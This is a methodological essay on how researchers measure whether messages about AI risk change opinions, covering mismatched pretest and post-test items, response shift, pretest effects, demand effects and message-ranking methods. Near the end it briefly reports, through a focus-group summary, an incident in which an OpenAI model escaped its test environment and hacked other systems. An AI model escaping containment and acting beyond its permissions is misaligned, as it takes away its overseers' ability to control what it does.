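The mismatched questions hid an effect on opinions about loss of control. The Doomsday group's answers fell slightly, with an inconclusive Bayes factor of 0.68, so a reader of the paper would think that several pages on catastrophic risk had not made people more afraid of losing control of AI. But compared with the neutral groups, agreement in the Doomsday group was 0.41 points higher than it would otherwise have been (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 0.6). This is probably the most interesting result in the data for anyone who studies arguments about AI risk.

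Asking different questions before and after also makes the measured change less precise, because a person's answer predicts their later answer to the same question better than it predicts their answer to a new one. The average of three answers normally varies less than a single answer, yet the change on safety testing, measured with three different items each time, had a standard error of about 0.10, compared with 0.08 for the single repeated question about society.

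### When a control group removes the error

The main comparison in the study, between packets with and without human-like language, largely escapes the problem. Both groups answered item set A before reading and set B afterwards, so the difference in levels appears in both changes and drops out:

[effect of packet 1 + (B − A)] − [effect of packet 2 + (B − A)] = effect of packet 1 − effect of packet 2

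For example, agreement with the loss-of-control items fell by 0.29 points among people who read about language models in human-like terms and by 0.41 among those who read the plainer version. Both falls are mostly due to differences between the questions asked before and after. The 0.12-point gap between the groups estimates the effect of the language, and chance alone could easily produce a gap that size. The mismatched questions do not undermine the finding that human-like language made no difference, which 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured when both technologies were combined. The other outcome was inconclusive.

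A researcher with a randomised control group can use quite different questions in the pretest and post-test if she analyses the results with covariate adjustment. The pretest then only has to predict post-test answers, and a question about trust in technology companies might do that quite well. Both groups must still get the same post-test.

The cancellation depends on the items working the same way in both groups, and near the top of the scale they may not. If almost everyone strongly agrees with a post-test statement, both groups will average close to 5, and a text that made people more worried will seem to have had no effect. This is called a ceiling effect, and switching from a statement that is hard to agree with to one that is easy to agree with can easily cause it.

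Cancellation also fails to give a general answer when a text affects some items more than others, which statisticians call an item-level heterogeneous treatment effect. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) examines this in antidepressant research, where a drug may relieve some of the symptoms on a questionnaire and not others. Something similar may have happened in Hou and colleagues' study. Agreement with the loss-of-control items fell by 0.35 points among readers of the two language-model packets and by 0.72 among readers of the two recommendation packets, a gap too large to be chance. Both language-model packets state that "nobody fully understands" how the models work. One post-test item was that AI may act in ways "not fully understood by anyone", and no pretest item resembled it. Readers who had just seen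 that claim in their packet may have become more worried about losing control of AI in general, or they may only have agreed more with that one item. The average of three items cannot distinguish the two, but the individual responses, which Hou and colleagues have published, should help.

### How much has to stay the same

Two questions can seem equivalent and still get very different answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every *occupation*, and that forecast reached 50% only in 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first, if it is later at all.

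The 2016 and 2022 surveys found gaps similar to that 69-year gap. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but their list of possible causes is a useful guide to what must be kept identical. One question defined full automation by tasks and the other by occupations. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had thought of a job that would be among the last to go. Any of these differences could have made full automation seem further off. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast from the task question, whose wording did not change, became 13 years earlier. A researcher who asked about tasks in 2022 and occupations in 2023 would have seen the forecast become 56 years later,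 moving from 2060 to 2116.

P(doom) is just as sensitive to wording. When Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median was 5%. When they asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second event is included in the first, so it cannot be more likely, but naming a cause evidently made the danger easier to picture. A campaign group that used the broad question in its pretest and the narrow one in its post-test could appear to double its readers' P(doom) without giving them anything to read in between.

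The answer format can change people's answers even when the question stays the same, and even a switch from buttons to a slider can have an effect. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the year in which AI would reach each one. They gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities. The typical forecast for machines that can do every task was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes a much larger difference in a 2023 survey by that institute, in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When they had to answer in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of some other events as examples, the median was about one in 15 million, which is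 750,000 times lower.

The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares shows how to handle this. They took their extinction question from Grace and colleagues but told respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", and had them choose from seven ranges instead of writing a number. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that both changes weaken the comparison with AI researchers, because the added condition rules out most of the ways governments might prevent a disaster. Neither change affects the rise in the audience's average from 50.5% to 56.9%, because both questionnaires used the same condition and ranges. The post-test also had a new question about how much people already knew about the subject, placed after the repeated questions, where it could not influence the answers to them.

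### Ways to use different questions

Researchers sometimes have a good reason not to repeat a question. For example, a quiz on an article's facts is useless the second time if people have looked up the answers. Researchers in education and psychology have developed several ways to vary the questions without mistaking a difference between the questions for a change in the people answering them.

One is to write two sets of items that measure the same thing, known as parallel forms, and to counterbalance them. Chance decides who gets form A first and who gets form B first. If the text has the same effect on both forms, the average changes are:

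A first: effect + (B − A)

B first: effect − (B − A)

The average of the two changes is the effect, and half the difference between them is the gap in item levels.

Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, tested *Bad News*, an online game that teaches people about manipulation by having them play a producer of fake news. In one experiment, 968 players rated the accuracy of one set of headlines from 1 to 7 before the game and a different set afterwards, with some seeing set A first and others set B. The average rating of true headlines fell by 0.27 points among people who saw set A first and rose by 0.32 among those who saw set B first, and both changes were statistically significant. If the researchers had used only one order, they would have reported that the game makes people trust real news less or more, depending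 on which order they chose. The two changes average 0.03 points, which is no detectable change, because they came from the headlines in set A being about 0.3 points more believable. Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling Item and Testing Effects in Inoculation Research on Online Misinformation*, had already found that the choice of items somewhat influenced results for the same game.

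Even with counterbalancing, the measured effect can depend on which items are used. In the 2022 experiment, people who had played the game rated the false headlines in set A about a quarter of a point lower for accuracy than people who had not. There was no such difference for set B. The overall fall of 0.11 points therefore averages an effect on one set with almost none on the other, and a third set might have given a different figure.

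A rerun of an Indian study of the game *Bad News* suggests that differences in difficulty between the items used before and after may not fully explain an apparent improvement. In the original study, 1,002 participants rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, always in the same order. Their ability to tell true headlines from false ones appeared to improve by 0.45 standard deviations. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, suspected that the second set was easier. They repeated the study with 150 Indian adults, counterbalanced the headlines and found no improvement. But the 74 people who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve either, although they should have appeared to if easier headlines were the whole explanation. Differences between the two studies' participants, or chance in the smaller sample,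 may have contributed.

Hou and colleagues used something close to parallel forms, without counterbalancing, for their questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm. In the pretest, a restaurant's chatbot gives wrong information about allergies and a customer nearly dies, while in the post-test it gets the opening hours wrong. To compensate, the errors in a business report are trivial in the pretest but cost a customer a large sum in the post-test. The matching seems to have worked fairly well, because no group's average ranking of any party moved by more than 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 3. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that everyone saw the items on blame, loss of control and safety testing in one fixed order, and recommend that future studies shuffle items within and across the two questionnaires. Shuffling across the questionnaires is a form of counterbalancing, and would also have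 dealt with the difference in levels.

The main drawback of parallel forms is lower precision. Suppose answers to the same items correlate at 0.8 between pretest and post-test, and answers to two parallel forms correlate at 0.5. By the formula for change scores, researchers using parallel forms then need 2.5 times as many participants for the same standard error. It is also unclear what would count as a parallel form of a single question such as P(doom). The two extinction questions from the survey of AI researchers are similar, but their median answers differ too much for them to serve as parallel forms.

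An easier method is to keep a few anchor items in both questionnaires and vary the rest. If agreement with the anchors rises by 0.3 points while the average on the other items falls by 0.9, the second set of varied items draws about 1.2 points less agreement than the first, apart from any change in opinion. However, the anchors bring back the repetition that the researchers wanted to avoid, and two or three of them give a noisy estimate. They must also measure the same opinion as the other items. The repeated question about AI's impact on society could not have served as an anchor for the items on loss of control, because a person may think AI is useful and still fear that nobody will be able to switch it off.

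Researchers can also measure the levels in advance, which is the simplest kind of statistical equating. They give both sets of items to people who have not read the article, then subtract the gap between the two averages from the change in the main study. With 200 such people, a standard deviation of one point and a correlation of 0.5 between the sets, the gap is uncertain by about 0.14 points either way. A larger main study does not reduce that uncertainty. The correction also assumes that the items have the same levels for both groups, which is doubtful if one group answered a year earlier.

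Subtracting a constant works only in the middle of the scale. Item response models avoid this by placing items and people on a common scale. In the Rasch model, the simplest of them and a relative of the one in the antidepressant study, the probability that a person agrees with a statement is:

1 / (1 + e^−(*opinion* − *location*))

where the location is higher for statements that are harder to agree with. Take an easy statement at −1 and a hard one at +1. A person whose opinion is at +1 has an 88% chance of agreeing with the easy statement and a 50% chance of agreeing with the hard one, a gap of 38 points. For a very worried person at +4 the chances are 99% and 95%, so a correction of 38 points would be absurd. The model needs many more answers than a simple subtraction, and most studies of AI-risk messages have only one or two items per opinion.

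### When the words stay the same and their meaning changes

An article can change what a question means to its readers, so identical questions may not measure the same thing before and after. In 1979 the psychologist George Howard and colleagues reported on a programme designed to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as *more* dogmatic afterwards, yet in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. Howard proposed that they had learned what dogmatism is and now judged themselves by a stricter standard. He called this a response shift. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define it as an effect that occurs whenever a change in what is being measured does not fully explain the observed change in answers.

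Response shift can happen in several ways. In recalibration, people change their internal yardstick. A patient who rates his back pain at 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain at 3 after a kidney stone has caused him much worse pain. Likewise, someone who calls herself "very worried" about AI might choose "somewhat worried" after reading about a researcher who gave up a career over it, although she is as worried as before. In reconceptualisation, people redefine what they are being asked about. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self-reported psychopathology* gives teaching patients about their illness as one possible cause, and an article about AI risk also teaches its readers. Before reading it, a person who is asked whether AI is dangerous may think of chatbots that make mistakes. Afterwards she may think of superintelligence, and her answer could change even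 if her views of chatbots and superintelligence have not.

This could be another reason why the packets in the study by Hou and colleagues had such different effects on the loss-of-control items. After several pages on recommendation systems, readers may have taken "AI systems" to mean software that suggests videos, which few people fear will become impossible to turn off.

People may also give some aspects of a subject more weight than before, which Vanier and colleagues call reprioritisation. Whether this is an error is debatable. A reader of the Doomsday packet might keep all her beliefs about what AI will do and still judge its overall impact more harshly, because catastrophe now matters more to her than convenience. Such a shift makes it harder for a doctor to tell whether a treatment improved a patient's health, but a campaigner would count it as persuasion.

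A control group cancels out differences between the two sets of items, because both groups answer both sets. But it does not remove response shift, because only the treatment group reads the article that changes how people understand the words. If this shift alone raises readers' answers to an item by 0.2 points, the estimated effect is 0.2 points too high, even in a perfectly randomised study.

Howard's remedy was to ask people afterwards to rate how they had been *before*, and to compare this "then-test" with the post-test, so that people make both ratings by the same standard. Suppose the AI group in the lighthouse study, whose average P(doom) rose from 15% to 22%, now recalls a starting figure of 10%. The change measured with the then-test would be 12 points instead of seven. But people reconstruct their past opinions partly from their beliefs about what ought to have happened. Vanier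 and colleagues note that people who expect a course to improve their skills, but gain nothing from it, tend to remember having been worse beforehand. Readers who assume that an article must have affected them could misremember their earlier opinions in the same way.

The Harvard survey has a mild version of this weakness, because Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known about the subject "before today". Of those who answered "a little", 60% had raised their estimate of the risk, compared with 22% of those who answered "a great deal". Some people may have arrived thinking they knew the subject well and decided, after an hour of argument, that they had known very little. If the people who changed their minds were especially likely to do this, the survey exaggerates the difference between the two groups.

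Response shift violates a formal requirement called measurement invariance. A questionnaire meets this requirement if people with the same opinion would give the same answers, on average, whichever group they are in and whenever they answer. Researchers can test for it when they have several items on one opinion. If an article makes people more worried about losing control of AI, their answers to all the relevant items should shift in the same direction and by roughly similar amounts. If answers to one item shift far more than the others, or in the opposite direction, people have probably started to interpret that item differently. Structural equation models, which estimate an underlying opinion from the pattern of answers, make this comparison precise.

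The models that test whether items changed meaning also rest on assumptions that an article about AI could easily break. According to *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, they require that only a minority of the items changed meaning, and that most of the people affected shifted in the same direction. An article that gives its readers a new idea of what "AI" is will affect every item that contains the word. All the answers then move together, as they would if opinions had changed, and the test does not detect the change in meaning. A study with a single P(doom) question cannot run the test.

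It is easier to write questions that leave readers less to reinterpret. Vanier and colleagues consider questions that call for a personal judgement, such as how *difficult* it is to climb a flight of stairs, especially prone to response shift. "How dangerous is AI?" is one such question. "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that AI will cause human extinction by 2100?" is less prone to it because it fixes the outcome, the date and the scale, though it doesn't specify what kind of AI. The campaign group could ask about "AI systems much smarter than people" in both questionnaires, so that everyone has the same systems in mind before the article describes them.

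## Does asking beforehand distort the answers, and can it be avoided?

Repeating a question word for word keeps the scale fixed, but answering it once may change how people read the article and answer the second time. Many researchers leave out the pretest for this reason, even though a study with a pretest can need hundreds fewer participants.

Suppose a woman in the lighthouse study writes 15% on the pretest, reads the AI article and then answers the same question again. She may remember her first answer and repeat it to avoid seeming fickle, which is called a consistency effect. The pretest may also have alerted her to the subject, so that she reads the article more closely than she would have in a newspaper, which is called pretest sensitisation. Closer reading probably helps a good argument, but it can also help a sceptic find the flaws in a bad one. She may notice that the same question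 comes before and after an alarming article, guess that the researchers hope for a higher number and give them one, which is a demand effect. Finally, the pretest itself may have started her thinking about extinction, in which case her answer could have changed even if she had read about lighthouses instead.

| What people do because of the pretest | Bias in a one-group study | Bias in a randomised comparison |
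|---|---|---|
| Repeat their first answer | Effect too small | Effect too small |
| Read the AI article more closely | Usually too large | Usually too large |
| Guess what the researchers hope for | Too large | Too large, unless the control group guesses it too |
| Think more about AI, whatever they read | Either way | None, if both groups change alike |

### Experiments on the pretest itself

Researchers can measure these distortions by randomly assigning who gets a pretest. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, did this in six studies and found that asking a question before and after the treatment gave about the same treatment effects as asking it only afterward, with much greater precision. In one of the studies, many students whose answers had changed said that their opinion had not. They had apparently forgotten their first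 answers, so they could hardly have been trying to stick to them. Clifford and colleagues advised researchers to measure opinions before and after whenever possible, and dozens of later studies cited them as their reason for doing so.

A much larger test gave a less reassuring result. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, recruited 13,163 American adults from three survey panels. Each person took part in six short experiments. Four of these, chosen at random for each person, measured their opinion twice, and the other two measured it once. Three of the six experiments had separate treatment and control groups, which made them Solomon four-group studies. The other three compared two wordings of a question.

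Measuring opinions both before and after shrank the effects by 20% on average (95% confidence interval: 11.5% to 28.5%). In one experiment, for example, participants learned that foreign aid takes up only about 1% of the US federal budget. On Prolific, the platform that the Existential Risk Observatory used, this raised support for foreign aid by 11.1 points on a 100-point scale among people without a pretest and by 6.8 points among those with one. The six studies by Clifford and colleagues were probably too small to detect a reduction of 20%.

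Since the effects shrank, people's tendency to repeat their first answer apparently outweighed any sensitisation or wish to please. In the experiments with separate groups, the reduction was 54% among people who correctly reported whether their answer had changed, and only 2% among people who got this wrong. This is the expected pattern if people need to remember an answer to repeat it. But the treatment itself made people more likely to misjudge their own change, so these two sets of people were no longer comparable, and Jordan and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

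They still recommend a pretest for most studies, because it also roughly halved standard errors. The abstract of the later version, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, recommends it slightly more cautiously, for "many" applications.

The lighthouse study shows what is at stake. If the article's true effect is five points, a 20% reduction gives an expected estimate of four, a bias of one point. Without a pretest there is no such bias, but the standard error is 2.2 points instead of 1.3. Researchers can compare the two designs by their expected squared error, which adds the square of the bias, *b*, to the variance. With *n* people in each group:

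squared error (post-test only) = 2*s*²/*n*

squared error (with pretest) = *b*² + 2*s*²(1 − *r*²)/*n*

With 200 people in each group, a standard deviation *s* of 22 and a correlation *r* of 0.8, the typical error (the square root of these figures) is 2.2 points without a pretest and 1.7 with one. The pretest wins despite its bias. As the study grows, the variance shrinks and the bias stays, so the two designs become equally accurate when:

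*n* = 2*s*²*r*²/*b*²

Here that is about 620 people per group. A campaign group that could afford more than 1,240 participants would estimate the size of the effect more accurately by asking only afterwards. If it only wanted to know whether the article has any effect, a pretest would still be better, because it reduces the standard error by 40% and the effect by only 20%.

Adding back the missing fifth would not be a sound way to correct an AI-risk study, because the change in the effect ranged from a 56% reduction to a 77% increase across the 18 combinations of experiment and panel. Some of that variation is chance, but none of the six experiments was about AI.

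### When there is no control group

These findings are less reassuring for a study in which everyone reads the same article. Both experiments on pretests compared the effects of treatments with and without an earlier question, so any rise that the pretest caused in everyone's answers cancelled out. In a study with only one group, that rise would be counted as part of the article's effect.

*Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* (McDonald and Hanmer, 2023) comes closer to the one-group design. McDonald and Hanmer randomly assigned online participants to one of two methods. Under the first, people read one argument or none and gave their opinion once. Under the second, they gave an opinion, read an argument, answered the same question immediately, then read another argument and answered again. One of the paper's two studies, with 1,969 people, was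 about whether Washington, D.C. should become a state. The other, with 2,002, was about whether the government should negotiate drug prices.

| Argument | Change in support, separate groups asked once | Change in support, same people asked repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. residents pay federal taxes | +5.6 points | +9.5 points |
| D.C. officials have had corruption scandals | −2.2 points | −9.2 points |
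| Negotiation could limit access to new drugs | −23 points | −51 points |

All three arguments looked stronger when the same people answered the question both before and after reading. Chance could explain the difference between methods for the tax argument and possibly for the corruption argument, but not for the drug argument, where repeating the question more than doubled the apparent effect. McDonald and Hanmer suggest that people treat the second question as an invitation to revise their answer. Some may assume that a survey wouldn't ask the same thing twice and so take the second question to be about the argument they have just read.

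Neither study can show why repetition inflated effects for McDonald and Hanmer but shrank them for Jordan and colleagues. Jordan and colleagues placed many of their questions close together and found that this mattered little, which weakens the obvious explanation that McDonald and Hanmer left no gap between theirs. The topics and arguments also differed. Another possible reason is that McDonald and Hanmer compared repeated answers with the same people's first answers, while Jordan and colleagues, in their experiments with separate groups, compared them with the answers of a control group that had also answered twice.

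The Existential Risk Observatory's one-group surveys look much more like the method that inflated effects. If repetition exaggerated their 6.8-point rise in P(doom) as much as it exaggerated the drug argument's effect, the true effect would be about three points. This estimate is only an illustration, since the exaggeration could be smaller or absent for a probability question about AI.

### Do people answer to please?

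Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, directly tested whether participants give the answers they think researchers want. They repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. This hardly changed the treatment effects. Even paying people to give the answers the researchers hoped for did not reliably produce them.

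According to *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, a researcher named Sood thinks demand effects look absent because online participants are not paying attention. This explanation weakens the reassurance that Mummolo and Peterson's results seem to offer campaigners, whose hopes are usually obvious. People who have come to hear a speaker do pay attention, and they have met the person who hopes to persuade them, whereas a paid panel member usually has no reason to care whether a stranger's hypothesis is right. The results therefore apply fairly well to an anonymous survey about an article, even a one-sided one, and much less well to a lecture hall or a campaign group's own supporters.

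Researchers who remain worried can put limits on the problem. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, propose creating demand on purpose, and tried the method on about 19,000 people in eleven standard laboratory games. In the lighthouse study, the researchers would tell a random half of each group that they expect high answers and the other half that they expect low ones. Suppose the results are:

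| Average post-test answer | Told to expect high answers | Told to expect low answers |
|---|---|---|
| Read the AI article | 23% | 21% |
| Read the lighthouse article | 18% | 16% |

The smallest effect consistent with these figures is 21 − 18 = 3 points and the largest is 23 − 16 = 7. The true effect should lie between them if the explicit hints influence people's answers at least as much as their own guesses about what the researchers want. The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* concludes that good design is usually enough to deal with demand effects and that such limits work well when doubts remain.

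### Ways to reduce the distortion

The traditional remedy is to put time between the two questionnaires so that people forget their first answers. Within a single survey, this seems to do little. Jordan and colleagues varied the amount of material between the questions, from none to about 20 short blocks, and each extra block made the effect slightly *smaller*, by a little over 1% of its average size. They advise caution because much of that material consisted of other experiments that also asked questions twice. They still suggest adding unrelated content where there is room, but they don't think a pretest should be dropped just because the survey is short.

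Waiting two weeks between the first and second questions might work better, but their surveys can't show this because most took under ten minutes. The delay would also cost more. If the correlation between first and second answers fell from 0.8 to 0.6, researchers using covariate adjustment would need about 1.8 times as many participants for the same standard error, plus extra to replace people who never come back. Outside events would also have more time to affect the answers.

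Mixing the important items with unrelated ones hides the subject of the study until people reach the article. Jordan and colleagues used questions about American football for this. The campaign group could ask about the chances of a pandemic, a nuclear war and a financial crisis as well as AI, so that the pretest looks like a general survey about the future. This should reduce sensitisation. It should reduce demand effects less, because by the post-test everyone in the treatment group has read a thousand words on the dangers of AI and can guess the purpose of the questions. Varying the items between the two questionnaires, as Hou and colleagues did, hides the repetition but brings back the problem of unequal item levels.

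The most reliable check is to randomly assign some participants to skip the pretest. A campaign group with 1,000 participants might give 800 of them a pretest and question the other 200 only afterwards, with half of each set reading the AI article. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the estimated effect in the smaller set has a standard error of 3.5 points. Comparing the two sets could then reveal that the pretest had tripled a five-point effect, but not that it had changed the effect by a fifth.

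People who run talks or courses often have no control group, but at no extra cost they can give the questionnaire to a random half of the audience on the way in and to the other half on the way out. Campbell and Stanley call this the separate-sample pretest-posttest design. Since nobody answers twice, the later answers can't repeat earlier ones or be affected by having seen the question before the talk, and random assignment makes the two halves similar. The organisers must still make sure that both halves stay to the end, and people on the way out may still want to please the speaker. The design is also less precise than asking the same people twice. If Kestin and Soares had split the 89 people they matched at Harvard in this way, and the answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error would have been about 5.3 points, almost as large as the 6.4-point rise they found.

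Some researchers avoid the pretest by having each person read both texts, in random order, and answer a question after each. This is a poor choice for arguments about AI risk, because the first text can affect the answer given after the second. If the AI article raises P(doom) by five points, and people who read it first are still four points higher after the lighthouse article, the first round of answers shows an effect of five points, the second shows 5 − 4 = 1, and the average is three. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, prove that averaging the rounds gives the right answer only if the average carryover is the same for both orders, which is implausible when one text is alarming and the other is about lighthouses. They also show that, under mild conditions, the usual test for unequal carryover is less likely to detect it than the first round alone is to detect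 the treatment effect. A study that finds "no significant carryover" may therefore have been too small to detect it.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Skipping the first questionnaire and asking people afterwards whether the article changed their opinion can produce misleading answers. In "Asking About Attitude Change" (2021), the political scientists Matthew Graham and Alexander Coppock showed that people asked how an attitude has *changed* often report what the attitude *is*. They call this response substitution. For example, someone who has feared AI for years might tick "much more concerned" after reading the article because it is the closest option to "very concerned".

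The experiments by Jordan and colleagues show how poorly people track their own opinions, even within a few minutes. After the post-test, participants said whether their support for a policy had gone up, gone down or stayed about the same since earlier in the survey. Among those whose answers had changed, 50% reported no change and 11% reported a change in the wrong direction. For a campaigner, it matters more how often a reported change is real. Of the roughly 7,450 reports of a change, only 41% matched a change of answer in that direction. In 47% of cases the answer was the same both times, and in 12% it had moved the opposite way. Some of the 47% may have shifted too little to choose a different option, so some of those reports may be right, but the number of people who say they changed is still a bad estimate of how many did.

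The best-known example in AI-risk outreach is Wilson's pilot study in *Effective AI Outreach*. Wilson had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts, with 25 readers per text: a summary of experts' worries, an explanation of how AI can pursue goals too literally, an analogy in which an eight-year-old must hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company, and a story about gradually losing control of AI. The whole survey took three minutes on average, and 79% of participants then reported more concern about catastrophic risks. Wilson concluded that public opinion on AI risk is very easy to influence.

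There was no pretest and no control group. Participants answered this question: "Has this reading impacted your concern about catastrophic risks from AI"? They had five options:

| Option | Share |
|---|---|
| Less concerned | 2% |
| No change | 19% |
| Slightly more concerned | 27% |
| Moderately more concerned | 31% |
| Much more concerned | 21% |

Three of the options are for more concern and one is for less, so a person ticking boxes at random would have a 60% chance of reporting more concern. Random ticking cannot explain much of the 79%, however, because it would have put about as many people in "less concerned" as in any other box, and only 2% chose that. But the uneven scale does signal which answer the researcher expects.

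Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, who he says had listened to him talk about AI for months. They can't account for the result either, because even if all 20 reported more concern, so did 59 of the 80 strangers (74%). The more serious problem is that nobody knows how many of the 79 people who reported more concern were already worried and used the question to say so. The texts may well have raised concern, but the survey cannot show by how much or in how many people.

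Wilson also cites an effect size (Cohen's *f*) of 0.228 as evidence that reading the texts had a moderate impact. In his analysis, *f* measures how much scores differed between the four texts, not the effect of reading any of them. With 100 people in four groups, chance typically produces an *f* of about 0.18 even if all the texts work equally well. His other figure, 0.176 for support for regulation, is close to that. The story about losing control had the highest scores, but as Wilson acknowledges, the differences between texts were not statistically significant.

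Adding a control group would not fix this question. Nearly everyone who had read about lighthouses instead would correctly say that the reading had not affected their concern about AI, but their answers would not show how many of the people who read about AI confuse their level of concern with a change in it.

Graham and Coppock propose a better question, the counterfactual format. Participants give their opinion now and then say what it would have been if they had not read the article. The researcher subtracts one answer from the other. Because people can report their present opinion separately, they are less likely to express it through their answer about change, and in Graham and Coppock's experiments this format was much less biased. Coppock and three colleagues used it in 2024 to study whether Donald Trump's indictments rallied his supporters, since researchers could not have kept a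 control group from hearing the news. The format still relies on people guessing what they would otherwise have thought.

### The case for retrospective pretests

A retrospective pretest, such as Howard's then-test, asks people after they read the article to recall what they thought before it. Over fifteen minutes, this is almost the same as the counterfactual format, but over a ten-week course the two differ, because a student's views might have changed without the course.

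Besides countering response shift, it avoids an earlier questionnaire that could sensitise people or give them an answer to repeat. Organisers need only one form, can include people who arrived late, and don't have to match two sets of anonymous questionnaires. It may also pick up changes that a coarse scale misses. In Jordan and colleagues' data, 19% of people who gave the same answer twice said their support had shifted, and some of them may have been right.

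The main weakness is still that an article can change what people remember, but in a randomised study researchers can check for this. Random assignment makes the two groups' real starting opinions similar, so their recalled opinions should be similar too. Suppose the lighthouse readers recall an average of 15% and the AI readers recall 10%. Apart from chance, the five-point gap can only come from an article's effect on memory. A researcher who compared recalled changes would get (22 − 10) − (17 − 15) = 10 points, twice the real effect. The post-test answers alone give the correct result, 22 − 17 = 5 points. She also should not use recalled answers for covariate adjustment, which assumes that the treatment did not influence the earlier measurement.

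Retrospective pretests are therefore most useful where an ordinary pretest is impossible, for instance when an organiser decides on the evening of a talk to find out what the audience thought of it. The results show how much people *believe* they changed, which is worth knowing, but an organiser should not report this as a measured change in opinion.

### Asking people to rate the messages

Other tests measure which message people like best, or how they react while listening, rather than any change in their opinions. Campaigners use the results to choose what to say, and often then describe the winning message as persuasive.

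The survey of 1,063 Americans in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, which is enough for a fairly precise ranking. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by children, and existential risk came last.

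MaxDiff prevents people from giving every message top marks by making them choose between messages, but the scores are purely relative. Suppose three messages would raise willingness to sign a petition by ten, nine and eight points. If people can judge this perfectly, the third will lose every comparison, although it works nearly as well as the first. Three useless messages would also produce a winner. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but their test could only show that people found those three messages less compelling than the other fifteen. The stated aim was to find out what would make people act, but the test didn't measure whether anyone acted or changed an opinion, so it relied on people knowing what would make them act.

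With three messages per theme, one weak message can also lower the whole theme's average. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality brought the mental health theme's average well below zero. Without it, the average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst.

Participants in a dial test listen to a script and turn a dial up or down as they warm to it or lose interest, which records their reactions second by second. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests, in July and August 2026, with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not.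 For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Engagious reports that this had "a sizable persuasive effect".

The published summary doesn't report the number of participants, their dial scores, or their opinions before and after the script. The rewritten script also differed in other ways. It used the word "dehumanizing" where the first had a warning that AI makes people dumber, and it included an acknowledgement that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have improved the reception, as could differences between the groups or a few vocal people in the room. Engagious may be right about the Hugging Face story. A plausible reason, based on the discussions, is that participants stopped treating catastrophe as conjecture once they heard about a real case.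 A randomised experiment could test this by giving some people the script with the story and others the same script without it.

Focus groups are good at producing such ideas because people explain what they find unconvincing, which they don't do when answering a P(doom) question. A ranking can also narrow 18 messages down to a few before a more expensive study. The low ranking of existential risk agrees with the result of Social Change Lab's British trial, which measured willingness to act.

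## Which outcome question fits the claim being made?

A persuasion experiment can have a control group, matching questionnaires and thousands of participants and still measure the wrong outcome. The article in the lighthouse study argues that companies will not be able to control AI systems much smarter than people. A question about how people feel about AI in general is too far from that argument, so answers may hardly change even among readers who accept it. If asked whether any researchers doubt that companies can control such systems, nearly every reader will say yes, but that question is so close to the argument that it tests only whether they remember the doubts they just read about.

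### Questions too far from the argument

In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was the same in 2026 as in 2023. Over roughly the same period, the share who named AI as a likely cause of human extinction almost tripled in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys. People answering Pew's question may be thinking of fake videos, job losses or poor customer service from chatbots, so their views on extinction are probably a small part of their answers. A group that used Pew's question to judge three years of campaigning would have concluded that opinions hadn't changed.

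A study also needs more participants when its outcome question is distant from the article's argument. Suppose an article raises worry about losing control of AI by 0.4 standard deviations, but changes answers about AI in general by only a quarter as much, or 0.1 standard deviations. Researchers then need sixteen times as many participants to detect the effect on the general question equally reliably. Some texts do change general attitudes, as Hou and colleagues' Doomsday packet did, but it was long and covered several kinds of danger.

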